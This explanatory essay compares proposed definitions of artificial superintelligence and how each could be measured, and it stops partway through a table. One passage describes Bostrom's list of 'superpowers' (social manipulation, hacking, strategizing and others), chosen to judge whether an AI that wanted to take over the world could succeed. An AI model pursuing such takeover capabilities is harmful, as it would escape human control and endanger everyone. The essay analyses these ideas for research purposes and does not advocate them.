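# Defining artificial superintelligence by measurable capabilities

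## Bostrom's definition and what it leaves unspecified

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is an AI system far more capable than humans. Writers usually contrast it with artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system about as capable as a human across most cognitive tasks. They disagree about how far ASI must exceed humans, at which tasks, and which humans it should be compared with. The best-known definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which counts an intellect as a superintelligence if it "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest".

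Bostrom's definition gives the general idea but no way to check whether a particular system qualifies. An operational definition states which observations or tests decide whether the term applies. In an example from the endnotes to Bostrom's book, the AI researcher Nils Nilsson defined human-level machine intelligence as AI that could do around 80% of jobs at least as well as people do. Given a list of jobs and a way to grade the work, two people who disagree about whether a system meets this definition could settle the question by testing it, though the 80% threshold and the way of counting jobs are open to dispute.

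### Good's machine and Bostrom's wordings

The idea is older than Bostrom's work. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British mathematician I. J. Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". This standard is very demanding because the machine must far surpass even the cleverest person alive in every intellectual activity.

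Good's argument for an "intelligence explosion" depends on the word "all" in his definition. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpasses people at all intellectual activities surpasses them at designing machines. Good concluded that it could design better machines and that an intelligence explosion would follow. He never specified how large a lead over people the word "far" requires. The only number he attached to the machine was an estimate of its monetary value. Starting from an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least 100 billion pounds to the world, he suggested valuing the machine at a "megakeynes", a million times as much, but added that it was uncertain whether the value would be positive or negative.

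Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, kept the comparison with the cleverest people. He defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Among these fields he counted social skills, wisdom and creativity in science. "Practically every" is weaker than Good's "all". Machine design might now be one of the exceptions, so an intelligence explosion no longer follows from the definition alone. Bostrom also excluded companies and the scientific community. They can do things that no individual can, but he did not count them as intellects, and he pointed out that a single human brain does much better in many fields, such as holding a real-time conversation.

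By 2014, Bostrom's definition compared superintelligence with "humans" instead of "the best human brains". Taken literally, this sets a considerably lower standard, since it is much easier to outdo a typical adult at chemistry than to outdo the best chemist. Bostrom probably did not intend this, because on the same page he describes an "engineering superintelligence" as one that vastly outperforms the best current human minds at engineering. A chapter later, he restates the general definition using "the best current human minds", but this time asks for superiority across "many very general cognitive domains" instead of virtually all domains of interest. He concedes that this is "still quite vague".

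The book contains two general definitions. The second restates the first with a tougher comparison group and a looser requirement on breadth. Later writers tend to quote the first. *AI as IA* (Erler and Müller, 2025), an essay on using AI to augment human intellect, is one example.

### Why the vagueness suited the book

Bostrom offered his 2014 definition as rough and provisional. He deliberately left open how a superintelligence might be built and whether it would have conscious experience. In an endnote, he also made no assumption about "true intentionality", meaning whether a machine's thoughts would really be about anything.

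Bostrom deliberately left open whether a superintelligence must run on a computer and whether it must be conscious. His book examines several routes to superintelligence: artificial intelligence, the emulation of a whole human brain in software, biological enhancement, brain–computer interfaces, and better networks and organizations. Requiring a computer would have excluded some of these routes before he examined them. His term is therefore broader than ASI, which covers only artificial superintelligence. He granted that consciousness might matter greatly for some moral questions, but his subject was how superintelligence comes about and what happens afterwards.

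Bostrom's argument also loses little by not specifying how far a superintelligence must exceed human performance. He holds that a system with no rivals, once above some minimum level, could work out how to acquire whatever abilities it lacks, so its exact starting level hardly matters. But an official deciding whether a law covers a particular model needs a specified margin.

### A performance standard with the details missing

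Bostrom's definition is already about behaviour, so making it operational does not replace a concept about minds with one about behaviour. "Cognitive performance" refers to what a system does, and whether a machine qualifies depends on how well it performs, not on whether it is conscious. Good's "intellectual activities" also refers to what a system does. Bostrom's 1998 phrase "much smarter" sounds more like a trait, but he seems to have meant the same thing by it, since the corresponding words in the *FAQ* on superintelligence he circulated that August are "greatly outperforms".

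Bostrom requires performance much better than human but doesn't specify the standard further. An engineer or legislator writing a checkable definition has to say whom the system must outperform, at what, by how much, and on whose evidence. Some definitions include only part of this. Nilsson's criterion of 80% of jobs gives the share and kind of task, but not which humans set the standard.

### Three forms of superintelligence

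Bostrom's own response to the vagueness was to split the concept into speed, collective and quality superintelligence.

A speed superintelligence can do everything a human intellect can, but much faster. Bostrom comes closest to giving a number here, explaining "much" as something like multiple orders of magnitude, which means at least a factor of a hundred. His example is an emulated brain running at ten thousand times normal speed, which could read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. Beyond that, he leaves readers to interpret "much" sensibly.

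A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose combined performance, across many very general domains, vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system. Without much notice, Bostrom has changed the comparison from a person to the best existing system of any kind, and he counts firms, countries and academic communities as cognitive systems. In 1998 he had refused to count organizations as intellects, but under this definition a sufficiently enlarged one could qualify as a superintelligence. The enlargement would have to be extreme. A 50% rise in world population would fall far short, but a planet with a million times Earth's population would qualify. If one scientist of the calibre of Newton or Einstein arises for every 10 billion people, that planet would have 700,000 of them alive at once.

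Bostrom ties this threshold to the performance levels of the early twenty-first century. He has to fix a date because present-day humanity might already come close to being superintelligent by the standards of the Pleistocene, when the population was at most a thousandth of today's.

Bostrom admits that quality superintelligence is the murkiest of the three. He defines it as a system "at least as fast as a human mind and vastly qualitatively smarter". By analogy, its intelligence would be at least as superior to ours as ours is to that of elephants, dolphins or chimpanzees. Most of his evidence concerns what these animals cannot do, rather than an inner quality. They lack complex structured language, make few tools or none, and plan ahead very poorly.

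These forms have no common unit for measuring "greatly". In *Superintelligence 5*, a set of notes for a reading group on the book, Katja Grace (2014) considered the task of finding a fact on the internet. A person running at ten times normal speed would find it ten times faster, but ten people searching in parallel would be only a bit faster than one. For quality, Grace observed, it is not obvious how to multiply by a factor at all.

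Bostrom also distinguishes between a superintelligence's direct reach, which is what it can do itself, and its indirect reach, which is what it could do after building something better. The three forms of superintelligence are good at different things now, but their indirect reach is equal because any of them could in time develop the others. A test of task performance measures direct reach, so a system could fail many tests and still be able to produce a successor that passed them all. The successor is what matters for Bostrom's argument about the future. But indirect reach cannot define superintelligence, because present-day humanity also has it if we eventually create some form of superintelligence.

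### The cognitive superpowers

Later in the book, Bostrom considers whether a familiar score, such as IQ, could express how capable a superintelligence is. He asks the reader to imagine learning that some future AI has an IQ of 6,455. Nobody would know what it could do. IQ scores are informative about people because researchers have data on how they correlate with success at school and work, and no such data exist for a machine far off the scale. The AI might even lack the general intelligence of a normal adult and just have special-purpose algorithms for answering intelligence-test questions.

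His alternative was to list tasks that would matter strategically and ask whether a system has the skills for them. A system that "sufficiently excels" at one of these tasks has what he calls the corresponding superpower. There are six:

- intelligence amplification, which covers AI programming and other research into improving minds;
- strategizing, or planning and forecasting well enough to reach distant goals against intelligent opposition;
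- social manipulation, or modelling and persuading people and institutions;
- hacking, or finding and exploiting flaws in computer systems;
- technology research, such as work on biotechnology or nanotechnology;
- economic productivity, the skills for intellectual work that earns money.

Bostrom writes that a full-blown superintelligence would greatly excel at all six. So he too reasoned from specific capabilities when he needed to say what a system could bring about, much as some later legal texts list dangerous capabilities. He chose the six to examine whether a digital agent that wanted to take over the world could do it, which is why the list includes hacking but not musical composition. He set no thresholds, so "sufficiently excels", like "greatly exceeds", leaves open how capable a system must be.

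Bostrom thought that building a machine with any one of the superpowers was probably "AI-complete", meaning about as hard as building general human-level AI. He also thought that a system with one of them, especially intelligence amplification, could use it to get the rest. If he is right, the choice of tasks for a test doesn't matter much, because a system that passes one will soon pass the others. But he allowed for exceptions, such as an engineering AI that is brilliant at technology research and lacks skills elsewhere. The more common such exceptions are, the more a verdict of "superintelligent" depends on which tasks the tester picked.

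### The complaint that the definition is fuzzy

Sebastian Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, called Bostrom's definition "provocative but fuzzy" and objected that Bostrom never defines intelligence in quantifiable terms. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly criticizes how little Bostrom discusses the nature of intelligence.

Benthall's objection is strongest against the part of the book that looks quantitative. Bostrom models the growth of a system's intelligence *I* with the equation d*I*/d*t* = *O*/*R*, where *O* is optimization power, the effort going into improving the system, and *R* is recalcitrance, the system's resistance to improvement. If the system contributes to its own improvement in proportion to its intelligence while outside researchers contribute a constant amount, then *O* = α*I* + β. With constant *R*, intelligence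 grows exponentially, producing the explosion. When Benthall lets recalcitrance also rise linearly with intelligence, growth settles towards a constant rate instead of exploding.

Nobody can use data to settle which model is right, because neither defines a unit for *I*. Growth that is exponential on one scale is linear on another. In the first model, for example, the logarithm of *I* + β/α rises at the steady rate α/*k*. The word "explosive" may therefore describe the choice of scale as much as the machine, until someone ties that scale to something observable.

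Benthall narrowed the tasks to those concerned with augmenting intelligence, arguing that only these domains matter for an intelligence explosion. This fixes the gap that "virtually all" left in Good's inference, because it makes the ability to improve AI a requirement instead of a likely by-product. But the narrower definition suits only that argument. It would exclude a system with extraordinary skill at hacking and persuasion but none at AI research, even though Bostrom's list of superpowers gives plenty of reason to worry about such a system.

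The complaint has a decent reply, and Good had made a version of it in advance. He defended his paper's speculative character by arguing that any endeavour needs the most speculation at the start, and that theory and experiment then correct it by successive approximation. Bostrom was in a similar position in 2014. He had no candidate system to classify, and he said explicitly that his argument did not depend on a breakthrough being near.

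A broad concept can be useful at that stage because many cases are clear without a threshold or a measurement. Bostrom could say that the chess program Deep Fritz was not a superintelligence because it was smart only at chess. Erler and Müller could use his idea of domain-specific superintelligence to distinguish Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, from AlphaZero, a less narrow program that reached superhuman level at Go, chess and shogi. This defense of a broad concept fails in borderline cases, where two well-informed people can apply Bostrom's definition to the same system and reach opposite answers without either making a mistake.

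### The open parameters

Writing the definition as a rule shows where such disagreements come from. Let *D* be a set of domains. For each domain *d*, let *s*(*d*) be the system's performance and *h*(*d*) that of the humans it must outperform. On one natural reading of Bostrom, the system is a superintelligence if *s*(*d*) ≥ *h*(*d*) + *m* in at least a share *q* of the domains, where *m* is the required margin. Bostrom gives words instead of values for these terms: "humans" for *h*, "greatly" for *m*, "of interest" for *D* and "virtually all" for *q*. The aggregation rule, which turns results on many tasks into one verdict, is also a choice, since someone could average the results instead of counting the domains passed.

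A definition may also require properties besides high performance, and it needs an agreed way to obtain the scores, but the formula covers neither.

| Parameter | Bostrom's wording in 2014 | What remains to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison group | "humans"; later "the best current human minds" | Whether the rival is a median person, the best expert in each field or a large organization |
| Margin | "greatly exceeds" | The size of the lead, and the unit for it |
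| Tasks | "domains of interest" | Which tasks count, and how finely to divide them |
| Aggregation rule | "virtually all" | How many failures to allow, and whether a large lead in one domain can make up for a failure in another |
| Further required properties | None | Whether the system must also act on its own, work fast or improve itself |
| Deciding test | None | Which evidence settles the matter, and who collects it |

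The parameters interact, because the way an examiner divides the domains changes the percentage in which a system passes. Suppose a system far outperforms the best human experts in nine domains out of ten and does worse than an ordinary adult in the tenth. It passes in 90% of domains, which many people would accept as "virtually all". If a second examiner splits the tenth domain into five smaller ones and the system fails each of them, the same system passes in nine out of fourteen, or 64%, which hardly anyone would call "virtually all".

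## Whom the system must outperform, and by how much

The comparison group and the margin, two of the open parameters, determine how demanding a definition of superintelligence is. Writers who have specified them disagree widely. The most lenient definition requires a system to do only slightly better than the best individual at each task, while the strictest requires it to outperform an entire research field and finish in a tenth of the time.

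### Every individual human

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, a paper from the AI company Google DeepMind, proposed a ladder called "Levels of AGI". It compares a system with adults who have the skill in question, so only people fluent and literate in English count when the task is writing English. Above level 0, which means no AI, the performance levels are:

- level 1, Emerging: equal to an unskilled human or somewhat better;
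- level 2, Competent: at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults;
- level 3, Expert: at least the 90th percentile;
- level 4, Exceptional: at least the 99th percentile;
- level 5, Superhuman: better than 100% of humans.

A system can reach a level in one narrow field or across a wide range of cognitive tasks. AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino acid sequence, is a narrow system at level 5. Morris and colleagues reserve the name ASI for a general system at that level.

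The step from level 4 to level 5 is much larger than the percentiles suggest. If a million people have a skill, a system reaches level 4 by matching roughly the 10,000th best of them, but to reach level 5 it has to beat the best. Morris and colleagues put Deep Blue and the Go program AlphaGo at level 4, even though Deep Blue had beaten the world chess champion. The only board-game programs they put at level 5 are AlphaZero and the chess engine Stockfish. They call these placements approximate and don't explain them, but one match against a champion is weak evidence that a program outperforms everybody.

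Level 5 requires a system to outperform all humans but, unlike Bostrom's definition, doesn't require it to do so "greatly". A chess program that wins 51% of its games against the world champion and one that wins every game both outperform 100% of humans, and a percentile cannot go any higher.

The standard is still demanding because a general system must outperform the best human at each task, and that is a different person from task to task. *Keep the Future Human*, an essay by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, points out that no single person performs at top-expert level on essentially all cognitive tasks. Only a large group of top experts would, if someone could combine them. Aguirre calls a system with that ability "full" AGI and reserves "superintelligence" for anything beyond it, so a system just short of Morris's ASI would be AGI by his definition.

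In a House of Lords debate in January 2026, *Superintelligent AI Debate*, Lord Tarassenko called the level 5 definition the best definition of ASI.

### A gap measured in human differences

One way to put "greatly" back is to take a familiar difference in ability and require the system to be that far ahead. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, used the difference between a person and a mouse. He called a system AI+ if it is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. Superintelligence, or AI++, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. If *I* is a measure of intelligence, the condition is:

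*I*(system) − *I*(best human) ≥ *I*(best human) − *I*(mouse)

Chalmers assumed, for the sake of argument, that some measure assigns a value of intelligence to any system. But his condition needs more than a ranking, because it compares the gap between a mouse and the best human with the gap between that human and AI++. Suppose that the mouse scores 1 and the human 100. The gap is 99, so AI++ starts at 199. If the logarithm of those scores is the better measure, equal gaps mean equal ratios between the original scores, and AI++ starts at 10,000 on the original scale. Both scales rank the mouse, the human and the machine in the same order, and the definition gives no reason to prefer either scale. The results of Bostrom's equation for the growth of intelligence also depended on the choice of scale.

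Chalmers also treated speed as separate from intelligence. Bostrom's example of a speed superintelligence, a human brain emulated at ten thousand times normal speed, would not even count as AI+ for him unless the original brain belonged to someone exceptional and the emulation improved on it.

In its model of AI progress, the forecasting group AI Futures (2025) defines an ASI as a system that outperforms the best humans by twice as much as they outperform the median professional, across nearly every kind of cognitive work.

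To give these gaps a unit, AI Futures imagines drawing endless samples from the process that produced the relevant group of people, as if from parallel Earths. It finds the percentile at which the AI would fall among them, then uses the normal distribution (the bell curve) to convert that percentile into standard deviations above the median. If *s* is the result, the condition for ASI is:

*s*(ASI) − *s*(best human) = 2 × [*s*(best human) − *s*(median)]

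The scale sets the median at zero, so an ASI must score three times as high as the best human. If the best human is 4 standard deviations above the median, a level reached by about one person in 30,000, the ASI must be 12 above it. On a bell curve, fewer than one person in 10³² is that far above the median. No survey of real people could show what performance at that level looks like, so the meaning of 12 depends on the model's assumptions about how capability continues past the human range.

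In a profession that admits only very strong candidates, the gap between the median practitioner and the best one may be small, which would make ASI easy to reach. AI Futures therefore defines the median professional as the person who would be at the median if everyone who took the SAT, the American college admission test, had trained for the job.

It also describes an ASI as able to fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States at the required level, if dropped into the present day with a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare. A lower milestone, top-human-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), has the same 95% condition but only requires the system to be at least as good as top human experts.

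### A company's worth of work

Comparing a system with an organization raises the bar in another way, because organizations can do things that no individual can. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, describes superintelligence as future AI "dramatically more capable than even AGI". They thought it conceivable that within ten years AI systems would exceed expert skill in most domains and carry out as much productive activity as one of the largest corporations of 2023. They offered this as a forecast, but it contains the statement's only checkable conditions.

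The corporate condition concerns the quantity of work a system can do. Enough copies of a system with ordinary professional skill could meet it, which is presumably why it is paired with the expert condition. A corporation's output also depends on its factories, contracts and customers, so it is a rough measure of cognitive ability.

In a remark recorded by Willison (2023), Sutskever pictured future AI as an automated organization that does science, engineering, development and manufacturing, rather than as a smart person. Altman later went much further, according to Cassel's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Sees a Future Beyond GPT-5 With Collective 'Superintelligence'*. He suggested that society itself might be the superintelligence, because nobody could achieve alone what people achieve with tools that others have built. If so, outperforming individuals is a very modest requirement.

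### A research field with ten years to spare

The most demanding detailed standard also comes from Google DeepMind. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) define ASI as a system that outperforms large collectives of human experts on virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. They base their idea of a continuum of intelligence on the Legg-Hutter score, a theoretical average over all computable tasks, but set no threshold on that score.

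The practical reason for setting the bar at large groups is that it avoids having to decide whether an ASI is one individual or many. That is hard to decide because a single ASI might consist of millions of instances working in parallel, as today's language models do.

Outperforming a collective here means beating the best result that a large, well-coordinated group could achieve if it could recruit from the whole human population, whether it relied on its best member or on a team of the ideal size. Extra people do not help with every task. Twenty thousand people would probably write a worse sonnet than one good poet, so the system has to beat the poet. The standard is therefore always at least as high as the best individual's performance, and it is far higher for large projects.

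As an example, Genewein and colleagues write that an ASI should reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend 10 years on a single problem with the technology and culture available in 2010. It should also work faster, "say by a factor of 10 or more".

If there are 20,000 experts, ten years of their work is 200,000 expert-years, or 5,000 forty-year careers. The system has about one year to produce something better. Hiring 200,000 people for one year would supply the same amount of labour but probably not produce the same result, because some research steps can't begin until earlier ones have produced results.

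Genewein and colleagues use these figures as illustrations, to give the definition "a bit more flavor". Their summary is less specific and refers to thousands of experts working for years. A ten-year project with 5,000 experts instead of 20,000 would take 50,000 expert-years rather than 200,000.

### Why the experts are stuck in 2010

The date is there because human performance changes over time. People with better tools, textbooks and education can do more, so a system that outperforms humanity today might not in twenty years.

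No system could meet the standard if the human groups had unlimited tools and time. Suppose a company announces a system that beats every human group at every task. A group with unlimited time could build the same system and have it do the task, which would give at least a tie. Genewein and colleagues judge that ten years with 2010 technology is too little for the experts to build an ASI first. Their judgment has some historical support, since the real AI field also started from 2010 technology and had not built one by 2020.

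Fixing the date at 2010 has a drawback, though, because beating that year's experts becomes weaker evidence over time that people with current tools couldn't keep up. Morris and colleagues left open whether the humans in a comparison may use tools, including AI. They give the example of a self-driving car. Comparing it with a driver who has no modern safety aids would not be very informative, because the realistic alternative is a driver who has them.

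The right comparison date depends on the purpose. A historian or forecaster who wants "superintelligence" to mean the same thing in 2030 and 2040 needs a fixed date. A safety official who wants to know whether a system outclasses the people supervising it should compare it with those people and the tools they use. AI Futures fixes its standard at the "present day", and Bostrom ties his threshold for collective superintelligence to the early twenty-first century.

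### When adding people no longer helps

Genewein and colleagues considered an alternative they call "human obsolescence", under which a system is an ASI if it performs virtually the same alone as it does with a large group of humans. This definition depends on whether people still contribute anything, so it doesn't require a specified margin over human performance.

They rejected it for two reasons. First, it sets a higher bar, possibly much higher, because people working with AI may extend their abilities far into the range of superintelligence. A system could then outperform every unaided research field and still benefit from human help. Second, they thought it encourages the common mistake of forgetting that, even if people could add no cognitive work, they would still have to direct the system towards outputs that humans find useful and worthwhile, and so would be far from obsolete.

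The objection about usefulness applies more to the name than to the criterion, which could be kept under a less grand name. A stronger objection to the criterion is that it sets the bar too high, at least for anyone who wants the term to apply before human help has become worthless. A mediocre system that ignores all advice could also meet the criterion, because it performs the same with or without people. To prevent this, the rules would have to let the humans overrule the system and do parts of the work themselves.

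### One system under every standard

A hypothetical system does slightly better than the best living person at virtually every cognitive task. On a task where the best person is 4 standard deviations above the median, the system is 5 above. Its copies together do as much work as one of the largest corporations. It makes as much progress on a major research problem in one year as 20,000 experts with 2010 technology would in four. When human specialists join in, its results improve by 5%.

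| Standard | What it requires | Is the system superintelligent? |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues, level 5 | Better than every individual human | Yes |
| Chalmers, AI++ | A lead as large as the gap between the best human and a mouse | No; it is only AI+ |
| AI Futures, ASI | 12 standard deviations above the median | No; it is at 5 |
| OpenAI, 2023 forecast | Above expert skill in most domains, with a large corporation's output | Yes |
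| Genewein and colleagues, ASI | More than 200,000 expert-years of progress in about a year | No; it manages 80,000 |
| Human obsolescence | No benefit from adding people | No; people add 5% |

Everyone in this example agrees on what the system can do. The two standards it meets are the ones that don't require a margin over the comparison group.

Meeting one of these standards also does not guarantee meeting another. With ten times as many copies, the system might outperform the 20,000 experts on problems that divide neatly into parts while remaining at 5 standard deviations on each task. A system at 12 standard deviations that is too expensive to run in large numbers could lose to 20,000 people on a job made up of millions of small, separate pieces.

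### Which standard fits "greatly exceeds"

AI Futures comes closest to Bostrom's general definition. It compares the system with the best people, as he did when he restated the definition, and it quantifies "greatly" as a factor of two, which is arbitrary, as any number would be. Chalmers's comparison with a mouse is closer to Bostrom's quality superintelligence, which is also defined by a comparison with animals.

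Genewein and colleagues set a higher bar than the general definition, because an intellect could greatly exceed every individual human at virtually everything and still fall short of a whole research field. Their bar is similar to the one for Bostrom's collective superintelligence, which must also outperform organizations.

No system can beat the best humans by a required margin on tasks where they already reach the maximum score. The best human spellers, for example, get every word right on an ordinary spelling test, so no system can score higher. Level 5 has this problem too, because a system that ties with the best humans does not outperform them. A definition has to either exempt such tasks or measure something else on them, such as speed or cost. The phrase "virtually all" may be enough to exempt them if there are few of them.

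### Which standard could be tested in advance

A developer or regulator would like to know whether a system is superintelligent before its release. Level 5 is the easiest to check, at least one task at a time, because examiners can compare the system with record holders and leading experts. But Morris and colleagues deliberately proposed no benchmark, and *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) concludes that the mapping from percentiles to levels needs to be specified further. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), existing benchmarks also lack robust comparisons with human performance.

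TED-AI can be tested in a similar way, by trying the system on a sample of remote jobs. The further gap between TED-AI and AI Futures's ASI is much harder to verify. Examiners could establish that a system beats the best human, but they would have no more capable people to use in calibrating the rest of the gap.

The corporate standard is a poor test to use before release because it depends on productive activity in the economy. Morris and colleagues made the same objection to OpenAI's earlier definition of AGI, which refers to economically valuable work. Legal or social reasons may keep a capable system from ever doing such work, so they recommended judging what a system can do, whether or not anyone has deployed it.

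Nobody can run the contest that Genewein and colleagues describe, because it would require 20,000 experts to work without modern technology for ten years. They acknowledge that measuring superhuman general intelligence with a finite benchmark is an unsolved problem. As a partial substitute, an examiner could choose a problem that a large field worked on from 2010 to 2020 and give the system a year to do better. But recent training text may include the field's results, so the developer would have to train a version of the system on material from before 2010. Even if the system did better than the field, that would not prove it could outperform the hypothetical experts, because real research fields are less well coordinated.

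Human obsolescence is easier to test, since it only needs people who are available now. Examiners would run the system alone and then with a team of specialists, and compare the results. The system fails if the team improves the results, but a lack of improvement doesn't prove that humans are obsolete, because a different team might have helped.

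## Which tasks count and how the results are combined

Two people can agree on the comparison group and the margin and still disagree about whether a system is superintelligent, because Bostrom's phrase "virtually all domains of interest" doesn't specify which tasks count or how to combine the results. Proposed sets of tasks range from everything a computer could simulate to a single part of one profession.

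### Every task a computer could simulate

Two AI theorists, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, used the widest possible set in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). According to *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), they surveyed about 70 informal definitions of intelligence before arguing that it "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formula for this idea gives the Legg-Hutter score:

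Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in *E*

The symbols have these meanings:

- π is the agent, meaning the system whose intelligence is in question.
- μ is an environment, such as a maze or a card game, that responds to the agent's actions and gives it rewards. The rewards determine what counts as success.
- *E* is the set of all environments that a computer program could simulate, with a limit on the total reward available in each.
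- *V*(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to earn in μ.
- *K*(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it.
- Υ(π) is the agent's score, which Legg and Hutter call its universal intelligence.

The term 2^(−*K*(μ)) halves an environment's weight for each extra bit of complexity, so simpler environments count more. If one environment needs a 10-bit program and another a 20-bit program (real ones would be far longer), their weights are 1/1,024 and about one in a million. If an agent can earn at most 1 in each, going from 0 to 1 in the second adds slightly less to its score than earning an extra 0.001 in the first.

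Legg and Hutter justified this weighting by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler hypotheses. Each of the tasks people care about most adds almost nothing to the score on its own, because simulating something like a hospital or a treaty negotiation would take a very long program. An agent earns a high score by adapting to many kinds of unfamiliar environments.

Hutter's theoretical agent, AIXI, gets the highest possible weighted average, though a specialized program can beat it in a particular environment. AIXI treats every computable environment as one it might be in, and starts by assigning higher probabilities to simpler ones. It updates these probabilities as it observes more, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward.

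Nobody can calculate the Legg-Hutter score, because no method can calculate *K* in general. To calculate *K* for an environment, a tester would have to find a program that simulates it and prove that no shorter program does. Some shorter programs may run for a very long time, and no general method can determine whether a program will eventually finish or run forever. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) cites this "halting problem" as the reason the score is incomputable. A tester who finds a 500-bit program knows that *K* is at most 500, but might never learn that a 300-bit program would also work.

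*Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) outlines a practical substitute in which testers would run the agent in a large sample of simulated environments and replace *K* with something computable, such as Levin's *Kt* complexity, which accounts for a program's running time as well as its length. The result would depend on the sample and on what replaces *K*.

The original score also requires choosing a programming language, because a program's length depends on its language. *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, an earlier statement of the same idea, points out that changing the language changes *K* by at most a constant that is the same for all environments. But *K* is an exponent in the formula, so a difference of 20 bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of about a million.

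*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) shows that, with a suitable choice of language, performance in any single environment can determine almost the entire Legg-Hutter score. If the shortest program in the language simulates chess and all other programs are very long, the score depends almost entirely on how well an agent plays chess. Legg and Hutter suggested requiring the simplest possible reference machine, which would rule out such tricks. Someone still has to choose the rule for selecting the machine, just as someone has to decide which domains are "of interest".

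Genewein and colleagues, whose definition of ASI requires a system to outperform a whole research field, say they don't use the score literally but to support the idea of a continuum, with AGI some way up, ASI much higher and AIXI at the top. They also consider replacing "all computable tasks" with tasks of current and future human interest, which would bring the score closer to Bostrom's wording. Strictly limiting the tasks this way would invalidate many of the mathematical guarantees about AIXI, so they mention a softer version that makes the relevant tasks more probable without excluding the rest.

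### Ten domains from human psychology

A practical test needs a finite list of tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI whose cognitive abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. It bases its tasks on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence, which psychologists developed by analysing more than a century of test results to find which abilities tend to go together in people. The theory divides intelligence into broad abilities, and those into narrower ones.

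Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten broad domains and gave each a weight of 10%. They left out physical abilities such as motor skills and touch, which fits Bostrom's restriction to cognitive performance. At launch they published scores for two OpenAI models:

| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Define a positive externality | 8% | 9% |
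| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a text | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip that meets several conditions | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse it | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall a conversation from yesterday | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil | 4% | 4% |
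| Visual processing | Recognize a shape after rotation | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Decide which of two notes is higher | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Copy as much text as possible in a minute | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

Each domain's score is the sum of scores for narrower abilities. GPT-5's 7% for reasoning consists of 2% for deduction, 2% out of a possible 4% for induction, 2% for understanding people's mental states and 1% for planning. The model scored 0% for adaptation, which involves working out an unstated sorting rule from feedback on whether answers are right or wrong.

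The battery specifies tasks but no fixed set of questions, so anyone can grade a system using the best tests available at the time. If a company trains a model on the questions in a popular benchmark, graders can rephrase them or write new ones. The drawback is that two graders may give the same system different scores. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this and leave readers to decide whether a grader's judgment is reasonable.

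In August 2026, the definition's official website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. By September, OpenAI had released a much more capable model, GPT-6 Astra, but *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), from November, still relied on the launch scores. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compared GPT-6 Astra's results with many proposed tests of general intelligence and found that some of the proposed dimensions had no direct evaluation.

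In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025), Adam Khoja, who helped write the definition, gave a 50% chance that a company would publicly release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. He expected ordinary engineering to close most of the gaps, but thought that long-term memory storage would need a breakthrough. A system could reach 95% with half marks for memory storage if it had full marks for everything else. In a later note on the essay, Khoja wrote that newer models had made him more confident in the forecast.

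This battery cannot identify a superintelligence, because its scale stops at the level of a proficient adult. GPT-5 had full marks for mathematics in 2025, so a model that proves famous open conjectures can't score any higher in that domain. Raising the ceiling would require harder tasks in each domain and a decision about what it means to be, say, three times as good as a person at reading. Hendrycks and colleagues don't attempt this, and their list of related concepts defines superintelligence in Bostrom's original words.

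### A different list of ten

Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* also uses ten categories drawn from psychology, but different ones. Eight are basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions (such as planning and resisting impulses). The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several faculties.

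Social cognition is one of DeepMind's ten categories, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues give 2% to understanding other people's mental states and include a few other social skills under general knowledge and vision. A system with very poor social skills could therefore get close to full marks on Hendrycks and colleagues' test but fail a whole category of DeepMind's. Hendrycks and colleagues also give 10% to speed, which DeepMind recommends measuring separately because it depends partly on hardware and network connections.

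These lists come from research on what people can do, which is a greater limitation for superintelligence than for AGI. According to DeepMind's paper, AI systems will probably have cognitive processes that humans lack, and no human test battery has a category for such abilities. If a superintelligence differed from people as much as people differ from elephants, as in Bostrom's comparison, the test results might omit some of its most important abilities.

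### Four ways to combine the same scores

Suppose a tester measures a system in five domains, on a scale where a human expert scores 1 in each. The system scores 3 in four domains and 0.01 in the fifth.

| Aggregation rule | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | (3 + 3 + 3 + 3 + 0.01) ÷ 5 | 2.40 |
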